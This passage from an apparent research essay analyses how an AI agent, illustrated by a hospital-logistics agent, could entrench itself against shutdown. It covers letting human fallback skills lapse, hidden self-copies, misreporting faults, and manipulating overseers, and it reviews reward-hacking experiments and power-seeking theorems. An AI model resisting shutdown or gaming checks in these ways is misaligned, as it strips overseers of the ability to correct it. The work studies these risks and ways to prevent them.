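For example, a reasonably useful fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now. Suppose it doesn't care whether it shuts down right after the first step or after a second step in which it finds nothing. Then it would rather find nothing now and 101 facts at the next step before shutting down than find 50 now and shut down at once. It would therefore give up 50 facts now to stay on for one more step.

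An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 is just patient enough for this, since it values 101 facts at the next step as much as 50.5 now. But the same agent would give up only 0.08 of one step's payoff to cut its risk of shutdown from 5 to 1 percent. Thornley's agent replaces certain shutdown with certain survival, while the hospital agent only reduces a risk that is already small. How much an agent will sacrifice therefore depends both on its patience and on how much the sacrifice lowers the chance that the overseer shuts it down.

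### What holds entrenchment back

An agent loses some of its payoff if entrenching itself means doing its task less well. To cut its risk of shutdown from 5 to 1 percent, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as two-thirds of its payoff at every step, but one with a discount factor of 0.5 would give up no more than 4 percent. Worse work also reduces the cost of removing the agent. If muddled records lower the fallback value from 120 to 60 but also lower output with the agent from 130 to 115, the removal cost rises to 55 instead of 70. Methods that improve the agent's work, such as small deliveries that save on storage, avoid these losses.

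The board might also notice what the agent is doing. Suppose it would then shut the agent down after the current step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 still gains from trying to cut its shutdown risk from 5 to 1 percent if the board's chance of noticing is below 68 percent. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, an 8 percent chance is enough for the attempt to leave it worse off on average.

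But a board that notices too late may not act. Suppose that discovering a deliberate plan makes the agent worth 30 units less to the hospitals. If the removal cost is still 10, the board has a 75 percent chance of switching the agent off. The chance falls to 50 percent at a removal cost of 30, and to 9 percent at 70. Monitoring therefore deters entrenchment mainly in its early stages, when there is the least evidence of it and the agent can most easily explain it as thrift.

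Punishing whatever looks like entrenchment may not help either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how AI systems and the people who support them evolve together. It finds that when people evaluate the systems imperfectly, strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply, or that evade control. In the hospital example, such a system would be an agent that never loses a manual but always has a good financial reason not to update one.

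A board that sees the removal cost rising could act before it is too high. Suppose the auditor's finding leaves a 50% chance of a fault that will cost 60 units a year from next year on, and otherwise nothing is wrong. Switching the agent off today would cost 10 a year. If the clerks stay in practice, that cost will still be 10 next year, so the board should wait and switch the agent off only if the fault appears. But if the removal cost will have risen to 70 by then, the board won't switch the agent off over a fault that costs 60. Waiting would then lose an average of 30 a year from next year on, compared with 10 a year for switching off today, so over two years or more the hospitals do better if the board switches the agent off today.

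An agent that entrenches itself too visibly may thus bring its shutdown forward. It might offer to keep the clerks in practice in exchange for staying on, but the board would have reason to doubt it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) takes from the theory of conflict the idea that a side whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining side may prefer to act while it can.

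Saklakov reaches a harsher conclusion for an AI that would lose nothing by seizing control. If both sides understand each other's incentives, no peaceful equilibrium exists, and the humans try to shut the AI down first. In that game, though, humans who act first against a cooperative AI still do moderately well. The hospitals would do moderately well only while the removal cost is low, so if the board waits too long, they no longer benefit from acting first.

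The board could keep the removal cost down instead of switching the agent off early. The off switch is worth 7.6 units a year when the removal cost is 10, but only 0.1 when it is 70. The board should therefore be willing to spend up to 7.5 units a year on keeping clerks and rehearsing a handover. If that costs more, a board that cares only about average output will let the skills lapse, even though it knows what it is giving up.

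Those who would pay for such precautions may also not be the ones who benefit. In Lo and Zhao's model, evaluating AI systems takes effort, and when everybody shares the benefits equally, people who leave the effort to others do better. Similarly, each hospital in the group could save money by dismissing its own clerks and relying on the others to keep theirs.

### Short horizons and myopic training

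If long horizons create the incentive, designers could build agents with short ones. Thornley warns that even a little patience can give an agent a reason to influence the shutdown button, and that an agent with no patience would be of little use.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to shorten the horizon without losing all foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow later. MONA credits it only with

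$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer approves an action if it looks useful for the future, and doesn't wait to see how it turns out. A hospital agent trained in this way would order next month's drugs because the overseer approves of stocking up. It would get no credit for anything that happens next month.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives an agent no control incentive over later states and rewards, meaning that its own payoff gives it no reason to influence them. Those later states include whether the board keeps the agent running next year. In the earlier formula, the discount factor is 0, so the agent's future is worth $r$ whatever the chance of shutdown. If the method works as intended, it removes the reason for strategic entrenchment as well as the reason to tamper with the button.

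The experiments in the MONA paper tested whether agents learn other undesirable multi-step plans, but none involved shutdown. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. With MONA, it collected less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests. In another, a model had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the application. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, and MONA did not.

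The third experiment used a simple grid world in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. The agent cheated more often when its horizon was longer. But when its overseer's approval was inaccurate, it needed a longer horizon to do the job well.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for this grid world. The agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Those figures relied on perfect approval, which Heath replaced with approval from a model that had learned from examples to judge actions. The best resulting agent still never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps,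 compared with about a million in the original, so more training might recover much of the loss.

Some loss will remain even with good training, because an agent can't learn a plan if its overseer doesn't see its merit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to make such a move. Farquhar and colleagues propose the method for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's, which they consider weak enough to handle with better monitoring.

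Short-sighted training also leaves several ways for an agent to become entrenched. The agent may pick up long-term goals from another part of its training, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA doesn't guarantee that the agent won't act on them. If the overseer approves, MONA also can't prevent harm done in one step, such as signing a ten-year contract with a single supplier.

The approval must also not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the loan task, the agent went back to hiding the nationality. A hospital board would make a similar mistake if it rated the agent's decisions by the following year's accounts, because those accounts would look worse if the board had switched the agent off in the meantime.

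Making an agent more short-sighted could worsen by-product entrenchment. Suppose writing a manual for the ordering system lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 units now and raises it by 0.1 at every later step by preventing errors. Leaving shutdown aside, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 expects a discounted gain of 9.9 units and writes the manual, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 expects only 0.1 and doesn't. A fully short-sighted agent would write it only if the overseer's approval rewarded it, which requires the board to value being able to manage without the agent.

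## Would agents with many different goals do this?

The agent in the horizon calculation earns a payoff only while it runs, so it obviously benefits from staying on. Other agents may want other things. The case that agents with many different goals would entrench themselves has four steps:

1. Most long-term goals go better if the agent keeps running.
2. A higher removal cost makes it more likely that the agent keeps running.
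3. The agent can raise the removal cost at an acceptable price, and often has no better way to stay on.
4. Capable agents with many different goals will therefore tend to raise it.

The board's threshold rule supports the claim about removal cost, at least for moderate faults. The claims about goals and about price are more contentious.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Omohundro argued that a chess robot has to stay on to play. He also argued that having more resources helps with almost any goal, because all computing and physical action takes space, time, matter and energy. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised such arguments into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, certain intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples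 include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi. The agent might serve people well as long as doing so gets it the most digits, and turn on them once it expects to get more without them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the argument about resources mathematically. The agent acts in several separate regions, and its utility is the sum of what it gets from each. If the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, can extract more resources there than it spends, and needs those resources to do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy interferes in that region. If it cares about the region a little, it still interferes whenever the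 gains elsewhere exceed the most it could lose in that region.

For a hospital agent that cares only about its orders, the clerks' skills are like a region it doesn't care about. It loses nothing when those skills fade, and it gains time to act. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model handles survival only crudely, because the agent is not part of the world it acts on. They can represent its death only with a rule that leaves it no effective actions. Their theorems therefore support the claim about resources better than the claim about survival.

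### Counting the options that shutdown removes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with survival more directly. It describes an environment as a set of states that an agent can move between, and a goal as a reward for each state.

Suppose the hospital agent can accept a shutdown or carry on, and that if it carries on it can settle permanently into any of three ways of working. Including being off, that makes four final states, and there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to them. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward accepts the shutdown if being off has the highest reward, which is true in 6 of the 24 cases, and carries on in the other 18.

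The proof starts with any goal that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the three ways of working. Under the new goal, the agent does better by staying on. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of alternatives, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

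"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible goals. If each possible future has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible future gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two futures averages 2/3, and one that can choose among three averages 3/4.

More power isn't always worth pursuing, though. In another of their examples, one route leads to three possible destinations, and a second leads more directly to two of the same three. The first route gives the agent more power, but it is the best route for only a third of goals, because it is a detour to the other two destinations. Entrenchment could also be a detour for an agent that only wants to complete this year's orders, since it has no use for running beyond this year.

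These theorems assume that agents choose optimally in environments they can observe completely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including learned ones. The extended results apply when the decision-making is retargetable, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect its behaviour.

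Developers don't choose goals at random, however. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar therefore count only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

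Training doesn't limit the rewards of states the agent never visited, so the swapping argument still works for those states. If an agent in a new situation can reach $n$ states that it can keep returning to, then $n$ out of every $n+1$ goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. With ten such states, that is about 91 percent.

The discount factor determines which states count towards $n$. The agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. A state counts if its discounted visits add up to more than one. Suppose the agent would reach a state ten steps later than it would have shut down, and then stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted visits add up to about 3.5, so the state counts. With a discount factor of 0.5, they add up to only about 0.002.

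Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit the training, and that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training. The last assumption doesn't fit the hospital agent, because after it lets the old scheduling program stop working, it goes on booking theatres and ordering drugs much as it did in training. The theorem better describes an agent that faces a sudden choice in an unfamiliar setting than one that slowly becomes indispensable.

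### Keeping options open and closing them for others

An agent that stays on keeps its own options open. Entrenchment does this too, but it also takes an option away from the overseer. The hospitals' board can still shut the agent down, but it can no longer do so and keep the wards running normally.

The agent also gives up something, because it can't quickly bring back a team of experienced clerks. This part of the reasoning of Turner and colleagues counts against letting the clerks' skills disappear. They expect an agent crossing a room to avoid immediately breaking a vase, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. If the clerks' skills had no effect on shutdown, most goals would likewise favour preserving them, at least when doing so has no drawback.

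The theorems therefore need two further assumptions to cover entrenchment. The agent's environment must include a board that is less likely to press the button when removing the agent would be more disruptive, and the options the agent protects by staying on must outweigh the ones it destroys.

A rough calculation shows how much the second assumption matters. Suppose that letting the clerks' skills fade has no downside for the agent and cuts its chance of shutdown from 37 to 1 percent. While it runs, the agent can again choose among three ways of working. Its goal assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to each way of working and to being off.

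| What the goal covers | Share of goals that favour letting the skills fade |
|---|---|
| Only what the agent itself ends up doing | 75% |
| Also whether the clerks keep their skills | 66% |
| The same, but the chance of shutdown starts at 16% | 58% |
| The same as the second row, but with only one way of working | 50% |

In the last three rows, the goal gives unrelated values to the same outcome with and without skilled clerks. Most random goals still favour entrenchment, but by a smaller margin. The margin disappears when the agent has only one way of working, because the agent then has no later choices to protect.

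*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a more general result. It measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that the agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything the alternative does and more. Staying on usually meets this condition, since the agent could do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by being off.

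Entrenchment doesn't pass the test so easily, because an entrenched agent can no longer bring about a future in which hospitals run well without it. Being entrenched and not being entrenched therefore each allow outcomes that the other rules out. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict the agent's more likely choice in every such case without more information about its goals.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first situation, and an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second. Similarly, whether agents would entrench themselves may depend on the sort of goals their training tends to produce.

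Tarsney adds that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power than about agents in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The hospital agent is in a world of competing parties. Entrenchment would keep it in its job, but the agent would still have to deal with suppliers, doctors and regulators.

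A gain in power for one party also doesn't always mean a loss for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others. The hospital agent and the board compete for power if the board might want to switch the agent off when the agent would rather stay on.

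### Would the agent's other goals stop it?

Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once. Staying on may help with one goal but harm others, so we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals and how much weight each one has. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes a behaviour is likely just because it is useful for most goals, but an agent that cares about people may still entrench itself.

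Take an agent whose only goal is the hospitals' output, whoever runs them. As before, they produce 130 with the agent, 120 after a removal if the clerks keep their skills, and 60 after a removal if they don't. Suppose the agent is certain that it has no faults, so it regards any bad news that reaches the board as a false alarm. If the clerks keep their skills, it expects the hospitals to produce

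$$0.63 \times 130 + 0.37 \times 120 = 126.3.$$

If the skills fade, it expects

$$0.99 \times 130 + 0.01 \times 60 = 129.3.$$

It therefore lets the clerks' skills fade, for the hospitals' sake. An agent that trusts the board's news would expect about 137.6 with skilled clerks and 130.1 without, because the board would switch it off when something really was wrong. The two agents have the same goal, but only the one that trusts the board keeps the clerks in practice.

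Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. That claim needs strong assumptions, because a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. Weaker assumptions are enough to predict that an agent would entrench itself in a hospital, since it only has to prefer staying on with a moderate fault to being replaced by clerks.

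Thorstad's dog drops its find on command, and an agent that respects people's wishes might likewise shut down when asked. But entrenchment can change those wishes. A board that depends on the agent may sincerely prefer to keep it running, and an agent that respects the board's wishes will then stay on.

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. Someone who sees an unattended albino snake for the first time usually won't steal it, because experience has taught them what theft is. According to Thorstad, today's leading AI models generalise in much the same way, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour them in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar themselves say that future work should examine this assumption.

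Generalisation may help less with entrenchment. An agent can learn to shut down when asked without learning to renew the licence for an old scheduling program. Developers could reward agents for leaving work in a state that others can take over, which is more relevant to entrenchment, but the benefits might take years to appear.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that an agent's desires are random and still doubts much of Bostrom's thesis. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but it doesn't follow that Gallow should try to become one, given the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. In the same way, staying switched on may be valuable to an agent without being worth the time and risk involved in securing it. Gathering resources first would delay an agent that only wants to deliver a carton of milk quickly.

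Gallow finds that rational agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires, and give them more choices later, but finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. In the hospital agent's decision, however, letting the skills fade both leaves less to chance and gives the agent more choices later. Gallow's results therefore give some support for expecting entrenchment when the agent gives up nothing for it, and much less when the agent has to give something up.

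Southan, Ward and Semler make a narrower objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent still has. If they are right, an agent has less reason to make itself hard to retrain. But it may still have reason to avoid being switched off, since it can act to prevent shutdown while it still has the goal that shutdown would frustrate.

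### Is entrenchment the best way to stay on?

Even if avoiding shutdown helps with most goals, an agent might have better ways to avoid it than becoming indispensable. Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. For an academic who wants tenure, publishing now and then is better than never publishing, but worse than publishing regularly. Becoming indispensable may likewise be better than doing nothing about shutdown but still be a poor choice.

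Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* argues that the more specific a strategy is, the more likely it is that some alternative beats it. For example, you could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket, but you wouldn't if someone else would sell you one for $400. Similarly, acquiring resources is hard to improve on as a general strategy, but there are better ways to do it than mining with pickaxes. Becoming indispensable is a more specific strategy than staying on, so it has more alternatives that could beat it.

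Instead of letting skills and records disappear, the agent could protect itself by doing better work or by being more open. If it raises output from 130 to 150 while the clerks keep their skills, the loss from removing it rises from 10 to 30, and the chance of shutdown falls from 37 to 16 percent. Openness helps because the board removes the agent when it gets bad enough news, and an agent that explains its orders and corrects its mistakes early gives the board fewer bad surprises. If the standard deviation of the news fell from 30 to about 4.3, the chance of shutdown would be 1 percent even if the loss from removal stayed at 10. Letting the skills and records disappear gives the agent the same protection, but an auditor could discover the plot.

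Openness protects an agent from removal only if its faults are small. If an agent is open about a fault that costs the hospitals 40 units a year, the board will remove it at a removal cost of 10 or 30, but not at 70. Entrenchment is therefore most attractive to the agents that the board has most reason to remove. An agent that does good work but could be removed over a false alarm has some reason to entrench itself too, though it could also try to make the alarms more accurate.

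An agent can both do better work and entrench itself. If output with the agent is 150 and the fallback value is 60, removing it would lose 90, and the chance of shutdown is about 0.1 percent. If the board gets fresh news at every step, the future is then worth about 88 units to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a payoff of 1 per step, compared with 5.9 for better work alone. Entrenchment is therefore worthwhile whenever the protection it adds outweighs what the agent gives up for it, even if another way of avoiding shutdown works better. The agent may give up nothing, or even save effort, when all it has to do is leave a manual unwritten.

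Openness is harder to combine with entrenchment, because an agent that explains its decisions would have to explain why it let the licence lapse. Openness also doesn't completely remove the temptation to become entrenched. A very patient agent with a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step could still nearly double the value of its future by removing that risk.

Some writers have argued that intelligent systems will cooperate with people because they benefit from it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates only while this gets it more than it could get by other means, such as taking resources by force. The hospital agent can't take anything by force, so it has good reason to cooperate and not to sabotage the hospitals. But it can become indispensable while still booking theatres and delivering drugs on time, and the benefits of cooperation give it no reason to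 keep the clerks in practice.

If the agent found a better way to stay on, that would not necessarily reassure the board either. Arbital points out that if a strategy would get an agent a certain result, we should expect a capable agent to do at least that well, whatever strategy it uses. The better way might be openness, in which case the board keeps its clerks and can still manage if it switches the agent off. But if the agent does better by disabling the button, the board is worse off than before.

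## Acting on the button and acting on the overseer's decision

An agent can avoid shutdown by disabling the button, or by becoming indispensable so that the overseer decides not to press it. For a faulty agent to be shut down, the overseer has to know about the fault, care about the harm it does, and judge that shutting the agent down would do less harm. The button then has to work. An agent can therefore try to avoid shutdown by interfering with the button, or by changing the overseer's beliefs, the overseer's values, or the actual consequences of pressing the button.

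Suppose the hospital agent has a fault that costs 40 units a year, and removing the agent would cost 10. The board ought to remove it and save 30. The agent could stay on in any of these ways:

| What the agent changes | Example | What happens | Effect on the hospitals, compared with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | It copies itself to a server that the technicians don't know about | The board presses, and the agent keeps running | Lose 30 |
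| The board's beliefs | It reports that the fault costs only 5 | The board doesn't press | Lose 30 |
| The board's values | It persuades the board to care less about the patients whom the fault harms | The board doesn't press | Lose 30, by the board's original values |
| The consequences of pressing | It lets skills and records disappear, so that removal costs 70 | The board doesn't press | Gain 30 |

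In the last row, the board has all the facts and values that the agent hasn't tampered with, and it is right not to press the button. Unlike in the case of the false report about the fault, an auditor would have nothing to correct. The board may regret having let the skills lapse over the years, but that doesn't make pressing the button a good idea now.

In *Human Control*, a formal study of shutdown, Carey and Everitt (2023) call a human vigilant if the human asks for a shutdown whenever leaving the agent on would be worse. They point out that an agent can obey every such request, leave the human's vigilance intact, and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human then has no reason to ask. They add a separate condition to exclude this.

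Accurate information can even help an entrenched agent. If the board wrongly believed its clerks were ready to take over, it would press the button and shut the agent down despite the removal cost of 70. The agent therefore gains by telling the board how hard it would be to replace, though perhaps not by explaining how that came about.

### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of its surroundings an agent has reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines these as diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some points stand for the agent's decision, some for its payoff, and the rest for other relevant factors. For example, in a diagram of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks, one arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another from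 those opinions to clicks. The system may therefore have reason to change users' opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably.

For the hospital agent, one path runs through the off switch:

$$\text{action} \to \text{off switch} \to \text{shutdown} \to \text{payoff}$$

Another runs through the board:

$$\text{action} \to \text{removal cost} \to \text{board's decision} \to \text{shutdown} \to \text{payoff}$$

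The agent can affect the removal cost by letting a licence lapse or leaving a manual unwritten. The removal cost affects the board's decision through the threshold rule, and the decision affects whether the agent shuts down. An agent that has shut down earns nothing more. The agent's action can also affect the decision by changing the board's beliefs and values, and it affects the payoff directly through the orders the agent fills.

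Designers need to keep the two middle arrows of the path through the board. If the removal cost didn't affect the board's decision, the board would switch the agent off regardless of what happened to the patients, and if the decision didn't affect shutdown, there would be no off switch. The hospitals can instead weaken the first arrow, the agent's influence on the removal cost, by keeping their clerks in practice. Designers can try to weaken the last arrow by making the agent's payoff depend less on shutdown, as MONA does by giving no credit for later rewards.

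### The test for a control incentive

According to Everitt and colleagues, a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's payoff. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather because it affects his grass, but his decision has no effect on it. He can control the sprinkler, which also affects the grass, so he has a control incentive on the sprinkler.

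The definition behind the test separates what a decision does through one variable from everything else it does. Write $R$ for the agent's payoff when it acts as well as it can. Write $R_{X_d}$ for its payoff if the variable $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a different decision $d$, while the rest of the world followed from the decision the agent actually made. The agent has a control incentive on $X$ if, for some $d$ and however it acts optimally,

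$$\mathbb{E}[R_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[R].$$

Suppose again that the hospital agent values a run at 10 units and a shutdown at zero, and that it can let the clerks' skills and records disappear without doing its own work any worse. If it does, it has a 1 percent chance of shutdown and expects 9.9 units. If the removal cost instead had the value it would have had if the agent had kept the clerks in practice, with nothing else about the agent's work changed, the chance of shutdown would rise to 37 percent and the expected payoff would fall to 6.3 units. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the removal cost.

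If no chain of arrows runs from the decision through a variable to the payoff, this difference is zero, because either the decision can't change the variable or the variable can't change the payoff. A chain shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, and the real numbers may not. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, so the calculations that use removal costs and discount factors are still needed.

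If designers make the off switch tamper-proof, they remove the arrow from the agent's action to the switch in the causal diagram. The agent then has no control incentive on the switch, but it can still affect the removal cost and, through it, the board's decision, so it still has an incentive to influence both.

Securing the switch may even push an agent towards entrenchment. Suppose the agent would have to give up 0.5 of its 10 units to disable the switch, which would prevent shutdown entirely, or 1 unit to entrench itself. The agent expects 9.5 units from disabling the switch, 8.9 from entrenchment and 6.3 from doing neither, so it disables the switch. Once the switch is secure, entrenchment becomes its best choice. The board is still better off with a secure switch, because it can use the switch whenever the news is bad enough.

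The test covers a single decision, which limits its use for a process as slow as entrenchment. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that researchers can treat an agent's whole policy as one decision, but then can't tell which of the policy's choices the incentive belongs to. That approach also works only if nobody else in the diagram adapts strategically. Researchers would need a richer model for a board that started keeping its own clerks because it expected the agent to neglect them.

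### Training an agent to ignore a path

One action can both do an AI's job and make shutdown less likely. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, imagines an AI whose job is to make money for its owner. It persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The stipend is income, so the AI is doing its job, but it also gives the owner a reason never to switch the AI off. Another commenter suggests looking inside the AI to see whether it counted the lower chance of shutdown in the plan's favour. The first commenter replies that motives can be hard to judge even in people, since a revolutionary may sincerely want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy and still end up in power.

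Designers could train an agent on an objective that counts only some of the causal paths from its actions to reward, instead of trying to read its motives. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify the right reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples, and the board's decision about shutdown would be another good one.

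To score an action $a$, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and estimate what the delicate part of the world, $Z$, would have been like after it. They then calculate

$$R(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

the payoff of the action with the delicate part held at its default. Whatever the action really does to $Z$ has no effect on the score, so the agent has no control incentive on $Z$.

Farquhar and colleagues test this in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1, and a short path gives 10 but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent also takes the short path.

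The hospital agent's designers could hold the chance of shutdown at one half, which would remove the agent's reason for strategic entrenchment. Renewing the licence for the old scheduling program would then score 0.5 × 10 = 5, and letting it lapse would score 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the agent would renew it.

But the agent still chooses the small deliveries, because they score 5 and full storerooms score 4.5. The storerooms empty, and the real chance of shutdown falls to one in ten, even though the agent has no motive to influence the board.

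An agent trained this way also has no motive to repair the damage. If the clerks leave for some other reason, it takes the new situation as given, as the agent in the simulation did once the person was in the river. It will write a manual only if that improves its own work.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part of the world to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. Removal cost doesn't seem stable in this sense, because clerks get out of practice whenever something else does their work, even if it isn't trying to become indispensable.

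Their second experiment simulated a case without stability, in which recommendation systems served ten types of users who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. When the training ignored effects that ran through users' preferences, those preferences drifted more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But the drift did not stop, and preferences drifted somewhat even when the system chose topics at random.

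Side effects can also look like manipulation. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) suggested scoring a recommender on what users would have clicked if their opinions hadn't changed. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticise this kind of construction in *Counterfactual control incentives*, using the example of a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents who carry an expensive sword. The players lose, overrate the sword and buy it. Even if the game's algorithm ignores how a match affects players' ranking of the swords, it still counts what they learn about the game, which also affects purchases. When what players learn is correlated with how they rank the swords, an algorithm that pursues the first can act as if it were manipulating the second.

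The researchers who devised the test for control incentives agreed that an agent may still influence a variable it has no incentive to control. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the broader term "impact incentive" for an agent's tendency to influence something either to gain utility or as a side effect. After path-specific training, the hospital agent would have an impact incentive on the removal cost but no control incentive. If the cheapest ways to run the hospitals mostly reduce the fallback value, removing the control incentive may not be much of an improvement.

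The method is also hard to apply. Designers need a correct causal diagram, and ordinary experiments usually can't isolate an effect that runs along one path over several steps, although simulations can. Designers also have to choose the default. If they choose an agent that does nothing, removing it causes no loss, and the threshold rule gives a 50 percent chance of shutdown at each step. An agent that plans for such a short life would neglect work that takes years to produce benefits.

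### Keeping the chance of a press constant

Designers could instead require the agent to keep the chance of a press at a fixed level. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from holding part of the world constant, because an agent with no motive to influence something may still change it. A fixed-chance rule would cover such changes. If small deliveries cut the chance of shutdown from one half to one in ten, the agent would have to keep more stock or raise the chance back to one half some other way.

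However, good work also makes the board less likely to press the button. When the hospital agent raised output from 130 to 150, with the fallback value still at 120, the chance of a press fell from 37 to 16 percent. The agent could restore the original chance by teaching the clerks its new methods until the fallback value reaches 140, which would be excellent for the hospitals. It could also do so by making the board think that it performs 20 units a year worse than it does, for instance by leaking unflattering reports or encouraging fears about AI. The rule allows both, and spreading doubt would probably take less effort than training clerks.

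An agent that is open with the board has the same problem. In the earlier example, openness cut the chance that the board presses the button from 37 to 1 percent by giving the board fewer bad surprises. To get back to 37 percent with the same removal cost, the agent would have to lower the board's average opinion of it by nearly 9 units. The rule therefore requires the agent to manage its reputation even though it has done nothing wrong.

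A fixed target also makes the agent respond to events it had no part in. If a scandal at another hospital worries the board, the agent has to reassure it. Designers could avoid this by comparing the chance of a press with what it would have been under some default action, but the agent would still have to offset the effects of its own good work. Under a fixed target, the agent's most reliable way to meet it might be to take the decision away from the board and give it to a random number generator that presses the button 37 percent of the time.

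Even if the board keeps the decision, the agent can manipulate the board without changing how often it presses the button. The discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an AI that causes presses people don't want and prevents an equal number they do want. Suppose the hospital board ought to press in 37 cases out of 100. The agent could conceal the fault in each of those cases and stage a false alarm in 37 of the others. The chance of a press would still be 37 percent, but every shutdown would be a mistake. An agent that values some runs more than others could gain from this by staying on for the ones it values most.

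A narrower rule would apply only when an agent's choice affects nothing except the chance that the button is pressed, as in the setting of Thornley's First Theorem. Designers want an agent in that setting not to change that chance. But entrenchment rarely happens in such a setting, because letting a licence lapse or emptying a storeroom also changes how the agent does its work.

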